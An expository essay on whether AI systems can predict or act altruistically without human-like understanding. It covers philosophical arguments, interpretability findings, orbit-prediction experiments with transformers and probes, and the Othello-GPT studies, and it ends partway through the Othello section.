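# Can an AI System Predict and Act Altruistically Without Human-Like Understanding?

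## What prediction, understanding and altruism mean here

Artificial neural networks forecast events, predict the paths of moving objects, share rewards with other agents and refuse requests to do harm. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about whether any of this requires human-like understanding or only statistical regularities learned from training data. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it is about what words mean, since "prediction", "understanding" and "altruism" each have a loose sense and at least one strict one.

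Altruistic behavior and apparent understanding don't always occur together. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) bred simulated robots, each controlled by a network with only 33 connection weights (numbers that set how strongly one unit drives another). In some populations, the robots evolved to give away the reward for most of the food they gathered. A large language model, a network trained to continue text, gives the opposite impression. When asked why generosity is good, it writes a sound paragraph about need and mutual trust without giving anything up.

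The robots cannot represent a reason for sharing, since their inputs are only distances to nearby objects and the colour of the walls. The language model has the reasons, or at least sentences that state them, but the paragraph doesn't show whether those reasons would guide its actions if it had something to give up. Experiments give reason to doubt that they would. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes work by Mancoridis and colleagues on what they call Potemkin understanding: a model correctly defines a concept, such as an ABAB rhyme scheme, then fails to apply it in ways that no person who could define it would.

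### Prediction and how models learn it

A forecast counts as genuine prediction when it is accurate on cases the system has not seen and adds information beyond what its users supplied. A program that looks up tomorrow's high tide in a stored table is accurate, but whoever computed the table did the predicting.

Language models acquire most of their abilities through next-token training. The model receives text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next.

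A half-trained model reading the phrase "birds can fly" might give "birds" a probability of 0.01 as the opening word, "can" a probability of 0.2 after "birds", and "fly" a probability of 0.1 after "birds can". The model's probability for the whole phrase is the product of the three, 0.0002. The penalty at each word is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the penalty for "fly" is 2.30. If further training raises the probability of "fly" to 0.6, its penalty drops to 0.51 and the whole phrase becomes six times as probable.

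Suppose that in the training text "birds can" continues with "fly" six times in ten, "sing" three times and "swim" once. A model gets the lowest possible average penalty here, about 0.90, by giving the three words probabilities of exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Giving each word a third would raise the penalty to 1.10. Training therefore rewards correct frequencies, however the model arrives at them. One model might tally which words have followed which, as the older n-gram models did. Another might encode something about wings and about penguins, and arrive at the same three numbers. Both would get the same score on "birds can", so the score can't show which method a model uses. But their predictions may well differ on a phrase that was not in the training text, such as "a bird with a broken wing can".

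An experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues shows both kinds of mechanism inside a single network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes it in full. The researchers trained a small network on worked examples of addition modulo 113, without giving it the rule. In this arithmetic, the count returns to 0 at 113, so 55 + 71 = 13. The network's accuracy on the training sums soon reached 100 per cent while its accuracy on unseen sums stayed low, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After around 10,000 passes through the same training sums, its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent.

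The researchers worked out what had changed by analysing the weights and disabling parts of the network. The network now represented each number *a* as an angle, *a*/113 of a full turn, and added two angles with the formula cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. It then scored each candidate answer *c* by how close the total angle came to zero after subtracting the angle for *c*. Sums wrap around at 113 automatically because a full turn ends where it began. With only one circle, 12 and 14 score nearly as well as a correct answer of 13, so the network used five circles at different speeds and combined the scores.

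For a long stretch of training, then, the error on familiar sums was close to zero and gave almost no indication of whether the network was using the table or the rule. An added penalty on large weights pushed the network from the table to the rule by favoring a compact solution over a sprawling one, and the researchers saw the change only when they used this penalty. Computer scientists call a learner's tendency to adopt one kind of pattern when the data fit several an inductive bias.

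The bias does not always favour the rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises a study in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi rides in Manhattan. The models predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but their performance collapsed when the researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours. The street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers. The detours were an out-of-distribution test, meaning they tested the models on cases that differ in kind from the training examples. Tests on ordinary rides held out from training had not revealed the problem.

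### Four accounts of understanding

In people, understanding means grasping why something happens or matters. People show it by explaining the thing, applying it to new problems and answering what-if questions. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) follows epistemologists who distinguish understanding from knowledge, because a person can hold many true beliefs about a subject without grasping the explanatory connections among them. Language models can now do all three, at least in text and with uneven reliability, but it is disputed whether that is enough to count as understanding.

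The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program could never be enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows only English, alone in a room, following English instructions for manipulating strings of Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and the man passes out answers so good that they think there is a Chinese speaker in the room. The man understands none of it. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes a narrow conclusion from a broad one. The narrow conclusion is that a program may make a computer appear to understand language without producing any understanding, because it works on the form of symbols and has no access to their meaning. The broad conclusion is that human minds are not computational systems either and must result from biological processes. Searle did not object to what he called weak AI,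 which, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, only simulates thought and is useful for studying the mind as a weather simulation is useful for studying the weather.

The best-known answer to Searle's Chinese room argument is the systems reply, which holds that the man is only one component and that the whole system of man, rule book, symbols and room understands Chinese. Searle responded that the man could memorise the rules and carry out every step in his head. He would then be the whole system, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This response assumes that any understanding in the man's head must be his own. A defender of the systems reply can reject that assumption, because the memorised rules might amount to a second system running on the same brain. That system would have no access to what the man knows in English, and he would have no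 access to what it knows in Chinese.

Searle's example is meant to show that no output, however good, can count as evidence of understanding. If he is right, every digital system that forecasts well or behaves kindly does so without understanding, and the only open question is how capable such systems can become. His position is coherent, but experimenters can't test it by studying a system's output.

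Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), apply a related argument to language models. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them, and they argue that a system trained only on linguistic form has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually impersonates one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander asks for help fending off a bear, it can't give a useful answer because it has never had access to the world the words refer to.

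Bender and Koller would accept a connection between words and something outside language as evidence of understanding. Their prediction that the octopus would fail to help the islander with the bear is now somewhat less convincing as an argument about language models. Current models would give the islander serviceable advice, since their training text, unlike the octopus's, often mentions bears. Bender and Koller can reply that the advice has no meaning for the model, but their argument would then rest on their definition of meaning rather than on the bear example.

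Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, dispute the definition. They argue that most words get their meaning from how their concepts relate to other concepts, rather than from reference to objects. Philosophers call this view conceptual role theory. A postage stamp, for example, could be made of clear glass, be too small to see, or be larger than a house for very large packages, and a society of intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. People know the word without having surveyed every possible stamp because they know how stamps relate to other things: one pays for a stamp, and the stamp gets a letter delivered. When credit cards changed what paying was, the concept of a stamp adjusted without anyone having to relearn it.

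If this view of meaning is correct, we have to examine how a system's internal states relate to one another to find out whether they have meaning, and can't rule it in or out from the training data or objective alone. A model could plausibly learn such relations from text because human concepts produced the text, much as someone can learn a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement because gravity produced the movement. Piantadosi and Hill do not claim that language models have all of human meaning. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, which models may lack to varying degrees.

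*Agentic Large Language Models* collects some evidence of the kind they ask for. Abdou and colleagues found that models trained only on text represent colour words internally in a geometry that corresponds to that of human colour perception. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a few examples of direction words in a grid world written out as text. The model extended the scheme to direction words it had not been shown, even after they rotated the world. It failed when they scrambled the mapping so that the words no longer formed a consistent scheme. This failure matters most, because a model that merely matched words to examples should have done just as well with the scrambled mapping.

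Other replies keep the definition but dispute what follows from it. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a speaker can refer to things without any contact with them. People can refer to the mathematician Peano because they belong to a community in which the name has a history, and a model trained on that community's writing may be able to refer to him in the same way. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) goes further and argues that even n-gram models produce meaningful text. This last claim also helps the sceptic, because if a table of word counts can produce meaningful sentences, then producing them is not evidence of understanding.

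In a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, language-technology researchers were split roughly evenly on whether training on text alone can give a model any non-trivial understanding of language. Many models now take in images as well as text, and some run code or delete files and observe what happens. *Agentic Large Language Models* accepts that this weakens the octopus argument, but adds that the feedback reaches the model mostly as more text, and that its authors know of no test of whether acting changes the model's internal representations.

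"Competence without comprehension" is the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett's phrase for doing something well without understanding it. *Beyond Competence* (Iashvili, 2024) applies it to AI. A pocket calculator is extremely competent at arithmetic but comprehends no mathematics. Termites build ventilated mounds and beavers build dams without needing to reflect on what they are doing. A chess program beats nearly everyone but, according to Iashvili, does not know that chess is a game, that it makes people nervous, or that a win can bring fame.

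Iashvili's calculator example is convincing. His chess example conflates understanding the game with knowing its place in human life. Most of the items on his list concern chess's place in human life, and a player could be ignorant of all of those while understanding very well why a particular pawn sacrifice works. He mostly asserts that language models lack comprehension, and several of his statements about what they cannot do describe systems from 2024 or earlier. His best evidence is a rigid answer from Google's Gemini model. Someone asked it whether misgendering a celebrity would be acceptable to avert a nuclear apocalypse, and its answer was that misgendering is never acceptable. A system that understood the rule's purpose would have recognized that the rule no longer served that purpose. One bad answer from one model proves little about models in general, but it does suggest that a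 test of comprehension, on this account, should check whether a system can tell when a rule no longer fits the reason behind it. Iashvili also allows that a future program might "sorta-comprehend" its own art, so he concedes that comprehension could come in degrees.

Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as a matter of degree. They start from the idea that understanding is seeing connections, and they distinguish three varieties by what is connected. A model has conceptual understanding when it ties the many descriptions of a thing to a single internal representation. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it links such representations into facts and updates them when the situation changes. It has principled understanding when it replaces a store of separate facts with the rule that generates them, as the network for modular addition did when it moved from the table to the circle.

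Each variety is supposed to correspond to something inside the model that researchers can find. Anthropic, an AI company, found a pattern of activity in its 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern appeared for the bridge's name, for descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", for mentions in other languages and for photographs, and it reached full strength only for that bridge. These results show only a correlation, but the researchers also raised the pattern to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

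The last step is an intervention, which changes a model's internal activity to test whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Interventions guard against a weakness of probes, the more common tool. A probe is a small model trained to read a quantity off another model's internal activity. It can find information that the other model never uses, and a powerful probe may compute the answer itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* therefore ranks evidence from interventions above evidence from probes, and both above evidence from behaviour alone. It also warns that interventions are scarce, because they require access to a model's weights, and that they mostly cover small models and narrow tasks. Almost none have been done on models acting as agents, with tools and memory.

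Beckmann and Queloz also describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run side by side. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 used one mechanism to estimate the sum at around 92 and others to work out its final digits, then combined the results to get 95. In logic problems, researchers found a circuit that handled the form of a syllogism correctly, but they also found that mechanisms responding to the plausibility of the content could override it. Models handled a valid argument about apples being institutions less well than a valid argument about apples being fruit. People have the same weakness but can notice and correct for it, an ability that Beckmann and Queloz regard as distinctively human.

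A mix of this kind would explain why models succeed on one wording of a problem and fail on another. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, decoded a simple cipher correctly in 51 per cent of cases when the hidden sentence was probable English and in 13 per cent when it was improbable, although the decoding procedure is the same. Later reasoning models do far better on such tasks, but their accuracy still varies with how probable the answer is as text. On the graded account, we should ask which mechanism produced a given answer and how often the model uses the better one, not whether it understands ciphers.

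This account is the most useful of the four for judging cases, because its claims about a particular model can be tested. It does not refute Searle, who would regard the circle of angles as another set of rules for manipulating symbols.

### Two senses of altruism

Altruism, too, can be defined by what a creature does or by what lies behind it, and biologists have long defined it by what the creature does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, an organism behaves altruistically when its behaviour raises the reproductive fitness, or expected number of offspring, of others and lowers its own. The organism doesn't have to intend anything. Vampire bats, for example, regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed that night. Sterile worker ants are the extreme case, since they leave no offspring and spend their lives caring for the queen's.

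In everyday speech, by contrast, an act is altruistic only if the person meant to help. Philosophers call this psychological altruism. In its strict form, it requires an altruistic motive, which is an aim to bring about another's good for its own sake, not as a means to reward, relief or approval.

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, argued that behaviour can be altruistic in either sense without being altruistic in the other. A mother who looks after her own child because she cares what becomes of it has an altruistic motive, but she is not an altruist in the biological sense, because caring for her offspring raises her fitness. A couple who adopt an unrelated child instead of having their own, purely to win their neighbours' admiration, have a selfish motive. The adoption is still biologically altruistic, because they give up offspring of their own to raise someone else's.

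Sober also argued that if good care of children is an advantage, parents who really care may well leave more descendants than parents who only pretend to. Natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, but it can produce creatures whose motives have nothing to do with spreading genes. How a disposition arose is a separate question from what it aims at. Beckmann and Queloz similarly observe that a language model's training objective reveals little about how the model meets it. We therefore cannot rule out an altruistic motive just because a model only ever learned to predict text, or conclude that it has one just because its developers trained it to be kind.

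The biological definition is hard to apply to most machines because they have no offspring. The robots that Waibel and colleagues bred are an exception, since their scores determined whose weights went into the next generation. For other systems, altruistic behaviour can be defined more widely as behaviour that benefits another at a cost to the one who acts, whatever produces it. The cost may be money, points in a game or reward during training, so an experimenter has to specify which, and over what period. The period matters because help that brings a return favour later looks altruistic at the time but not over a lifetime, which is why some biologists think "reciprocal altruism" is a misnomer. Where there is no identifiable cost, as when a chatbot answers a question clearly, the behaviour is prosocial, meaning simply that it benefits others.

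Two questions, then, apply to any accurate forecast or generous act. The first is what produced it, including both the training or selection behind it and the mechanism inside the system. The second is what the system would do if the surface cues changed. Many birds, for example, feed whatever young they find in their nest, which works well because those young are nearly always their own. If a cuckoo lays an egg there, the birds feed the unrelated chick that hatches, because it is still a chick in their nest.

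## A model that predicts planetary orbits

Both questions are easier to answer when scientists already know the rule, as they do for planetary motion. Researchers can train a network on orbits, confirm that it predicts them, and then check whether it has learned the rule or something else that fits the orbits.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

In the early seventeenth century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse, a stretched circle, with the sun at one of its two focal points. An astronomer using his method fits an ellipse to a planet's past positions, then uses Kepler's other laws to predict when the planet will reach each point on it. The forecasts were almost perfect. But Kepler couldn't explain why planets follow ellipses, and his method didn't help with problems other than orbits.

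Isaac Newton later traced the ellipses to a force. The sun and a planet attract each other with strength

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ is the planet's mass, *m*₂ the sun's mass, *r* the distance between them and *G* a constant. Kepler's ellipses follow from this formula and Newton's laws of motion, and so does the path of a thrown stone.

Suppose a planet follows a circular orbit at one astronomical unit (AU), the Earth's average distance from the sun. One astronomer forecasts its position using only Kepler's method. Another uses the force law, under which the sun would pull the planet a quarter as hard at twice the distance. Their forecasts agree until the sun's mass changes. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, the first astronomer would have no reason to change the forecast, since the planet's past positions would still fit the same ellipse. The second could calculate that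 the pull had halved, that the planet was now moving at exactly the escape speed for the lighter sun, and that it would leave for good. If the sun's mass doubled instead, the planet would drop into a narrow ellipse, with its closest approach to the sun at a third of its old distance.

### Accurate forecasts for unseen solar systems

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests which of the two astronomers a trained network resembles. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each. Each system's sun had 0.5 to 5 times the mass of ours, and the shapes of the orbits matched those of known planets around other stars. The simulation left out the planets' slight pull on one another. Each system yielded a sequence of 1,000 observations, spaced a week apart in half of the sequences and six months apart in the others. The researchers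 turned positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins.

They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, on 20 billion tokens to predict the next token. The model had 109 million parameters, or adjustable weights. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions reached an *R*² above 0.9999. *R*² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.

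A high *R*² is easy to achieve here because a planet is often close to where it was a week earlier. The researchers therefore compared the transformer with a baseline that repeats the last known position. One step ahead, the transformer's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the baseline's, and a hundred steps ahead it was still roughly 1,000 times smaller, so the transformer was really predicting the orbits.

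### The inductive bias probe

The researchers devised an "inductive bias probe" to find out whether the forecasts relied on Newton's law. It gives a model a few examples of a new task and infers the model's inductive bias from its answers on new cases, rather than reading its internal activity as an ordinary probe does. A world model is an internal representation of a domain's state and of the rules by which that state changes. A network that has one should favour rules that depend on the state when it generalises.

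The procedure is easiest to follow in a toy domain that the researchers also tested. A walker moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1, and the network sees only the moves. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both leave the walker at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The probe has four steps:

1. Toss a coin for each position to give it a label, 0 or 1, and label 100 sequences of moves according to where they end.
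2. Fine-tune a copy of the trained network on those examples, which means training it further on this small set.
3. Have the copy label sequences from outside the set.
4. Start again with new coin tosses and a fresh copy, 100 times in all, and compare the labels that the copies give to pairs of sequences.

Write φ(*x*) for the state in which sequence *x* ends, and *m*(*x*) for the label that a copy gives it. Two scores summarise the comparison, one for respecting states (R-IB) and one for distinguishing them (D-IB):

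R-IB = P( *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′), given that φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′), given that φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′) )

A copy that labelled every sequence 0 would respect states perfectly, since two sequences with the same end point would always get the same label, but it would score 0 for distinguishing states. The researchers rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

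On the five-position line, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them, even though its top prediction for the next move was always legal. Models trained on the board game Othello showed a similar gap. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same two measures for the line. Both networks trained on the same data with the same objective, so the difference came from their architecture.

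Planets need a more general version, because their state is a list of continuous quantities: the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Two orbits almost never share a state exactly, but their states can be more or less alike. The researchers made 100 small datasets in which the label was a weighted sum of the state quantities, and fine-tuned a copy of the transformer on each. For every pair of held-out sequences, they then measured how closely the copies' answers agreed:

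*Î*(*x*, *x*′) = − average over the copies of ( *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x*′) )²

The value is zero if the copies always give the two sequences the same answer, and it falls as the answers move apart. The researchers calculated the same quantity, *I*\*, for what they call an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state directly. Finally they sorted the pairs into groups by the oracle's value and averaged the transformer's value within each group:

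IB(*a*, *b*) = average of *Î* over the pairs for which *a* ≤ *I*\* ≤ *b*

If the transformer generalised from the Newtonian state, its average would match the oracle's in every group, and a plot of one against the other would follow a 45-degree line. The actual curve was far from that line. The transformer gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and its answers also differed between orbits whose states were nearly the same.

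### Five false laws

The probe shows that the transformer did not generalise from Newton's quantities, but it doesn't show what the transformer did instead. To investigate, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict the force itself. They first used the eight planets of the real solar system, giving it the true strength and direction of the sun's pull at 1 per cent of the points. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor. The task should have been easy, because the pull always points straight at the sun and the researchers had rescaled the forces so that the strongest pull on each planet was 1. This removed the masses from the problem and left only the planet's position, which the transformer was already predicting. Given the same examples, an oracle that averaged the forces at the two labelled points with the most similar true states predicted the forces well.

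The next test used 10,000 simulated systems and only the strength of the force. The researchers made it deliberately easy. They included two labelled points from every test system in the training examples, and they tested the model on points whose states resembled ones it had trained on. Then they applied symbolic regression, a computer search through combinations of simple operations for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of predictions, each covering many solar systems. From the oracle's predictions it recovered *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² all five times. From the transformer's predictions it returned these formulas:

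| Sample | Formula proportional to the force | Quantities in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/*r* + *m*₂) | distance, sun's mass |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) | planet's mass |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) | planet's mass |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) | distance, planet's mass |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) | sun's mass |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates "as if it constructs different laws for each sample". The words "as if" are important because one fine-tuned model made all the predictions, and a single model computes a single function. This kind of search tends to return nested sines and cosines when no short formula fits. The table is therefore good evidence that the predictions followed no compact law, but weaker evidence that the transformer held five separate laws.

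Another objection to the test is physical. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, for the same reason that heavy and light stones fall at the same rate, so a model that sees only positions has little chance of working out *m*₁. A second experiment mostly answers this objection. The researchers trained a new transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with comparable masses, in which each body visibly moves the other. The search then returned *m*₁/exp(*r*). This force weakens with distance, but at the wrong rate. Increasing the distance from 1 to 2 cuts it to 37 per cent of its former value instead of 25 per cent.

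In an appendix, the researchers gave a similar problem to three general language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from each of five solar systems, along with the true strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The researchers told the models that a planet was orbiting a sun, but not that the values to predict were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The formula search gave a force proportional to *m*₁ for o3 and Gemini, and to 1/(*m*₂ − 0.50) for Claude.

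None of these formulas contains distance, but this is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. A formula based on mass alone can fit most of the variation in the data, whatever the models had worked out, because the true forces differed more than tenfold between the five systems and much less within each one. In the one prompt the paper prints, the planet moves inwards from 27.0 to 25.6 AU, which strengthens the pull by only 11 per cent.

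Later language models have done better on problems of this kind. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a benchmark in which models work out the laws of simulated worlds, describes a model that identified a force that weakens as 1/*r*, so that doubling the distance halves it. The model wrote the law as working code and explained it correctly. This is one published success, and the model recognised the law as a textbook one, the form gravity would take in two dimensions. It still had to work out that the familiar inverse-square law did not apply.

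### An objection to the test

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge that the orbit experiment was meant to detect. They repeated the experiment but left the trained transformer unchanged, and estimated the force from its internal activity with a linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum of activity values. On 50 test sets from outside the training range, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. A linear probe on the raw positions had a correlation of only 0.45, so the first probe's accuracy came partly from the transformer's processing. After full fine-tuning, the transformer's own force predictions had a correlation of 0.05 with the true force.

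Fine-tuning had weakened the information about speed and distance in the deeper layers but left the information about mass intact. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of fine-tuning examples, in which the sun's mass was always 1. They also found that fine-tuning can make a model look better than it is. Their networks predicted a simulation of exploding stars badly, but full fine-tuning cut the error in estimated energy from 140 per cent to 18 per cent by teaching the network the quantity being tested.

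This criticism is serious for the test on the real solar system but weaker for the test on 10,000 simulated systems, where the sun's mass ranged from 0.5 to 5. The evidence that the unchanged transformer contains Newton's law is also incomplete. A formula search on the probe's readings gave 0.1/*r*² plus a complicated combination of sine terms. A simpler candidate on the same list, 1/(1/*r* + 1.16), grows with distance, whereas gravity weakens. Internò and colleagues also did not intervene on the force information to check that the transformer uses it to predict orbits.

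Both groups may be right, since they measured different things. A model's activity can contain information about the force that the model doesn't use when it learns a related task. We would say a person understood the force only if they used that information on the new task.

### How the design decides between ellipses and forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the transformer failed. Their first explanation is that it had to learn the layout of space from the data. Each of the 7,000 bins on an axis had its own token, and each token began training as a random list of 768 numbers, so nothing in the lists indicated that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501.

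Liu and colleagues examined the trained model that the first group had released and looked for a direction in those lists that put the tokens in their true order. The best linear fit had an *R*² of about 0.86, and under this fit a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. They argue that a model with such a poor map can hardly calculate distances, let alone their inverse squares. They concede that the transformer might store a better map nonlinearly. Its accurate forecasts suggest that its later layers recovered much of what the token lists lacked.

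Experiments on a simpler problem, a point swinging back and forth along a line, showed what a good map requires. With *V* bins and *D* training tokens, the shortfall from a perfect map followed

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

By this formula, halving the number of bins removes about 60 per cent of the shortfall, and doubling the data removes about 55 per cent. But fewer, wider bins make the predictions less precise, so Liu and colleagues dropped the bins and had the transformer receive and output the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

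The first group had tried this too and found that tokens worked better. A forecast many steps ahead feeds each prediction back in as an input, so small errors grew until the simulated planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. Liu and colleagues solved this problem by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the transformer to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, the models that used ordinary numbers beat the models that used tokens at every dataset size.

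What these models learned depended on the context window, the number of past positions a model can use at once. With a window of 100, linear probes could read off the dimensions and orientation of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, with an *R*² of about 0.998, but the fit for the force was only about 0.9. With a window of 2, the fit rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse. Windows between these sizes gave intermediate results. Liu and colleagues call the model with a window of 100 Keplerian and the one with a window of 2 Newtonian.

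They chose a window of 2 because of the form of Newton's equations. Over a short time step Δ*t*, a planet's next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + pull × Δ*t*²

The first two terms continue the planet's path in a straight line, and the last term bends the path towards the sun. Suppose a planet circles the sun at distance 1, in units where the pull at that distance is also 1, and Δ*t* is 0.2. If it was at (0.980, −0.199) one step ago and is now at (1, 0), continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The pull shifts it 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

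### What the designers supplied

The same formula implies that subtracting the straight-line path from a good prediction leaves the pull, however the model made the prediction. With a window of 2, a linear probe could therefore find the two components of the force in almost any model that predicts well and keeps both positions in its activity. This makes the high score for the force weaker evidence of a discovery than it seems. Two other findings are more informative. The probe also recovered the overall strength of the force, which simple subtraction doesn't provide, and it recovered the ellipse less well, which counts against the idea that the model was fitting one.

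The researchers chose the short window because they already knew that the next position depends only on the last two. They also knew to look for a force, and they acknowledge that their method would not find a law that nobody had thought of. But the transformer had to learn from the orbits that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. The short window is a much smaller hint than the one Lemos and colleagues gave their network in an earlier project, which Vafa and colleagues cite. That project built Newton's laws of motion into the network before it recovered the law of gravity.

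The original design made the force almost undetectable. Each bin was 0.0143 AU wide. Over one week, the sun's pull shifts the Earth about 0.0145 AU, or about one bin, from where a straight line through its last two positions would put it. For Jupiter, the shift is about 1/27 of a bin. In the sequences with six-month intervals, the Earth would appear on alternate sides of the sun, and the formula for short steps would give a shift of almost 10 AU, about five times the width of the Earth's orbit. With such data, it makes sense for a network to fit a curve to a long history of positions.

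So prediction training does not always cause the failure that Vafa and colleagues found, since the Newtonian model was also trained only to predict the next position. But training for accuracy does not make a model more likely to learn the force law either. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, Keplerian models with longer windows made the most accurate long-range forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors in any one of them.

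A system that acts can also perform well despite having a poor model of the dynamics. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) studied three AI systems that control simple simulated machines, such as a pendulum or a cart that balances a pole. Each system has a component meant to predict how its internal representation of the machine will change after an action. The researchers ran this component forward and compared its predictions with the representations the system formed when the same actions were carried out. Some systems earned high rewards even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. For one system, tested on 30 tasks, reward was uncorrelated with prediction accuracy.

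Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then removed the parts of that system that had learned which actions lead to good results, and made it plan using only its internal predictions. It did as well as before where those predictions were accurate, but its performance dropped sharply where they were poor, as in the versions that learned the pendulum and the cart from images. In those versions, the removed parts had been making up for a bad model of the physics.

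None of the orbit experiments includes a sun whose mass changes, the case that most clearly separates Kepler from Newton. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model with the force law could predict situations unlike any in its training data. But they gave the sun the same mass in every simulation, and two positions reveal a planet's velocity but not the strength of the sun's pull, which takes at least a third position to work out. Their Newtonian model has therefore learned the pull of one particular sun. If that sun lost half its mass, the model would still calculate the old pull and predict that the planet stays in its orbit, the same mistake Kepler's astronomer makes.

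## A model trained on Othello moves

Internò and colleagues did not intervene on the orbit model, but other researchers have intervened on networks trained on the board game Othello, where the hidden state is a 64-square board.

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A player who can't trap anything misses a turn. A disc placed on move 5 may have changed colour several times by move 40, and the list of moves doesn't include its current colour.

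### Legal moves without a board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from the moves so far. Each game was a sequence of up to 60 tokens, one for each square where players can place a disc. The network never received a board or the rules, and nothing in the tokens indicated that C4 lies next to B4. The main training set was 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, so there was no strategy to learn.

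On unseen games, the network's most probable move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorised games can't explain this. The researchers trained another network without any games that begin with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. Those games make up a quarter of all possible games, but the network's error rate was only 0.02 per cent. Some boards from the missing games also arise after other openings, but the network was trained only on moves.

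### Reading the board

To find out whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to read off whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time, only slightly better than on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, itself a small two-layer network, was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong 26 per cent of the time on an untrained network, so it couldn't compute the board from just any record of the moves. This counts against the objection, which *Agentic Large Language Models* repeats, that the probe computed the board and the network didn't.

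*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) removed most of this doubt by changing the labels. Its linear probes classified discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). They were 99.6 per cent accurate at the best layer, compared with 75 per cent for probes that classified discs as black or white. The two sets of labels contain the same information once one knows whose turn it is, but "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, and a linear probe is too simple to make that switch. The first linear probes had failed because they were trained to identify a disc's colour instead of whose it was.

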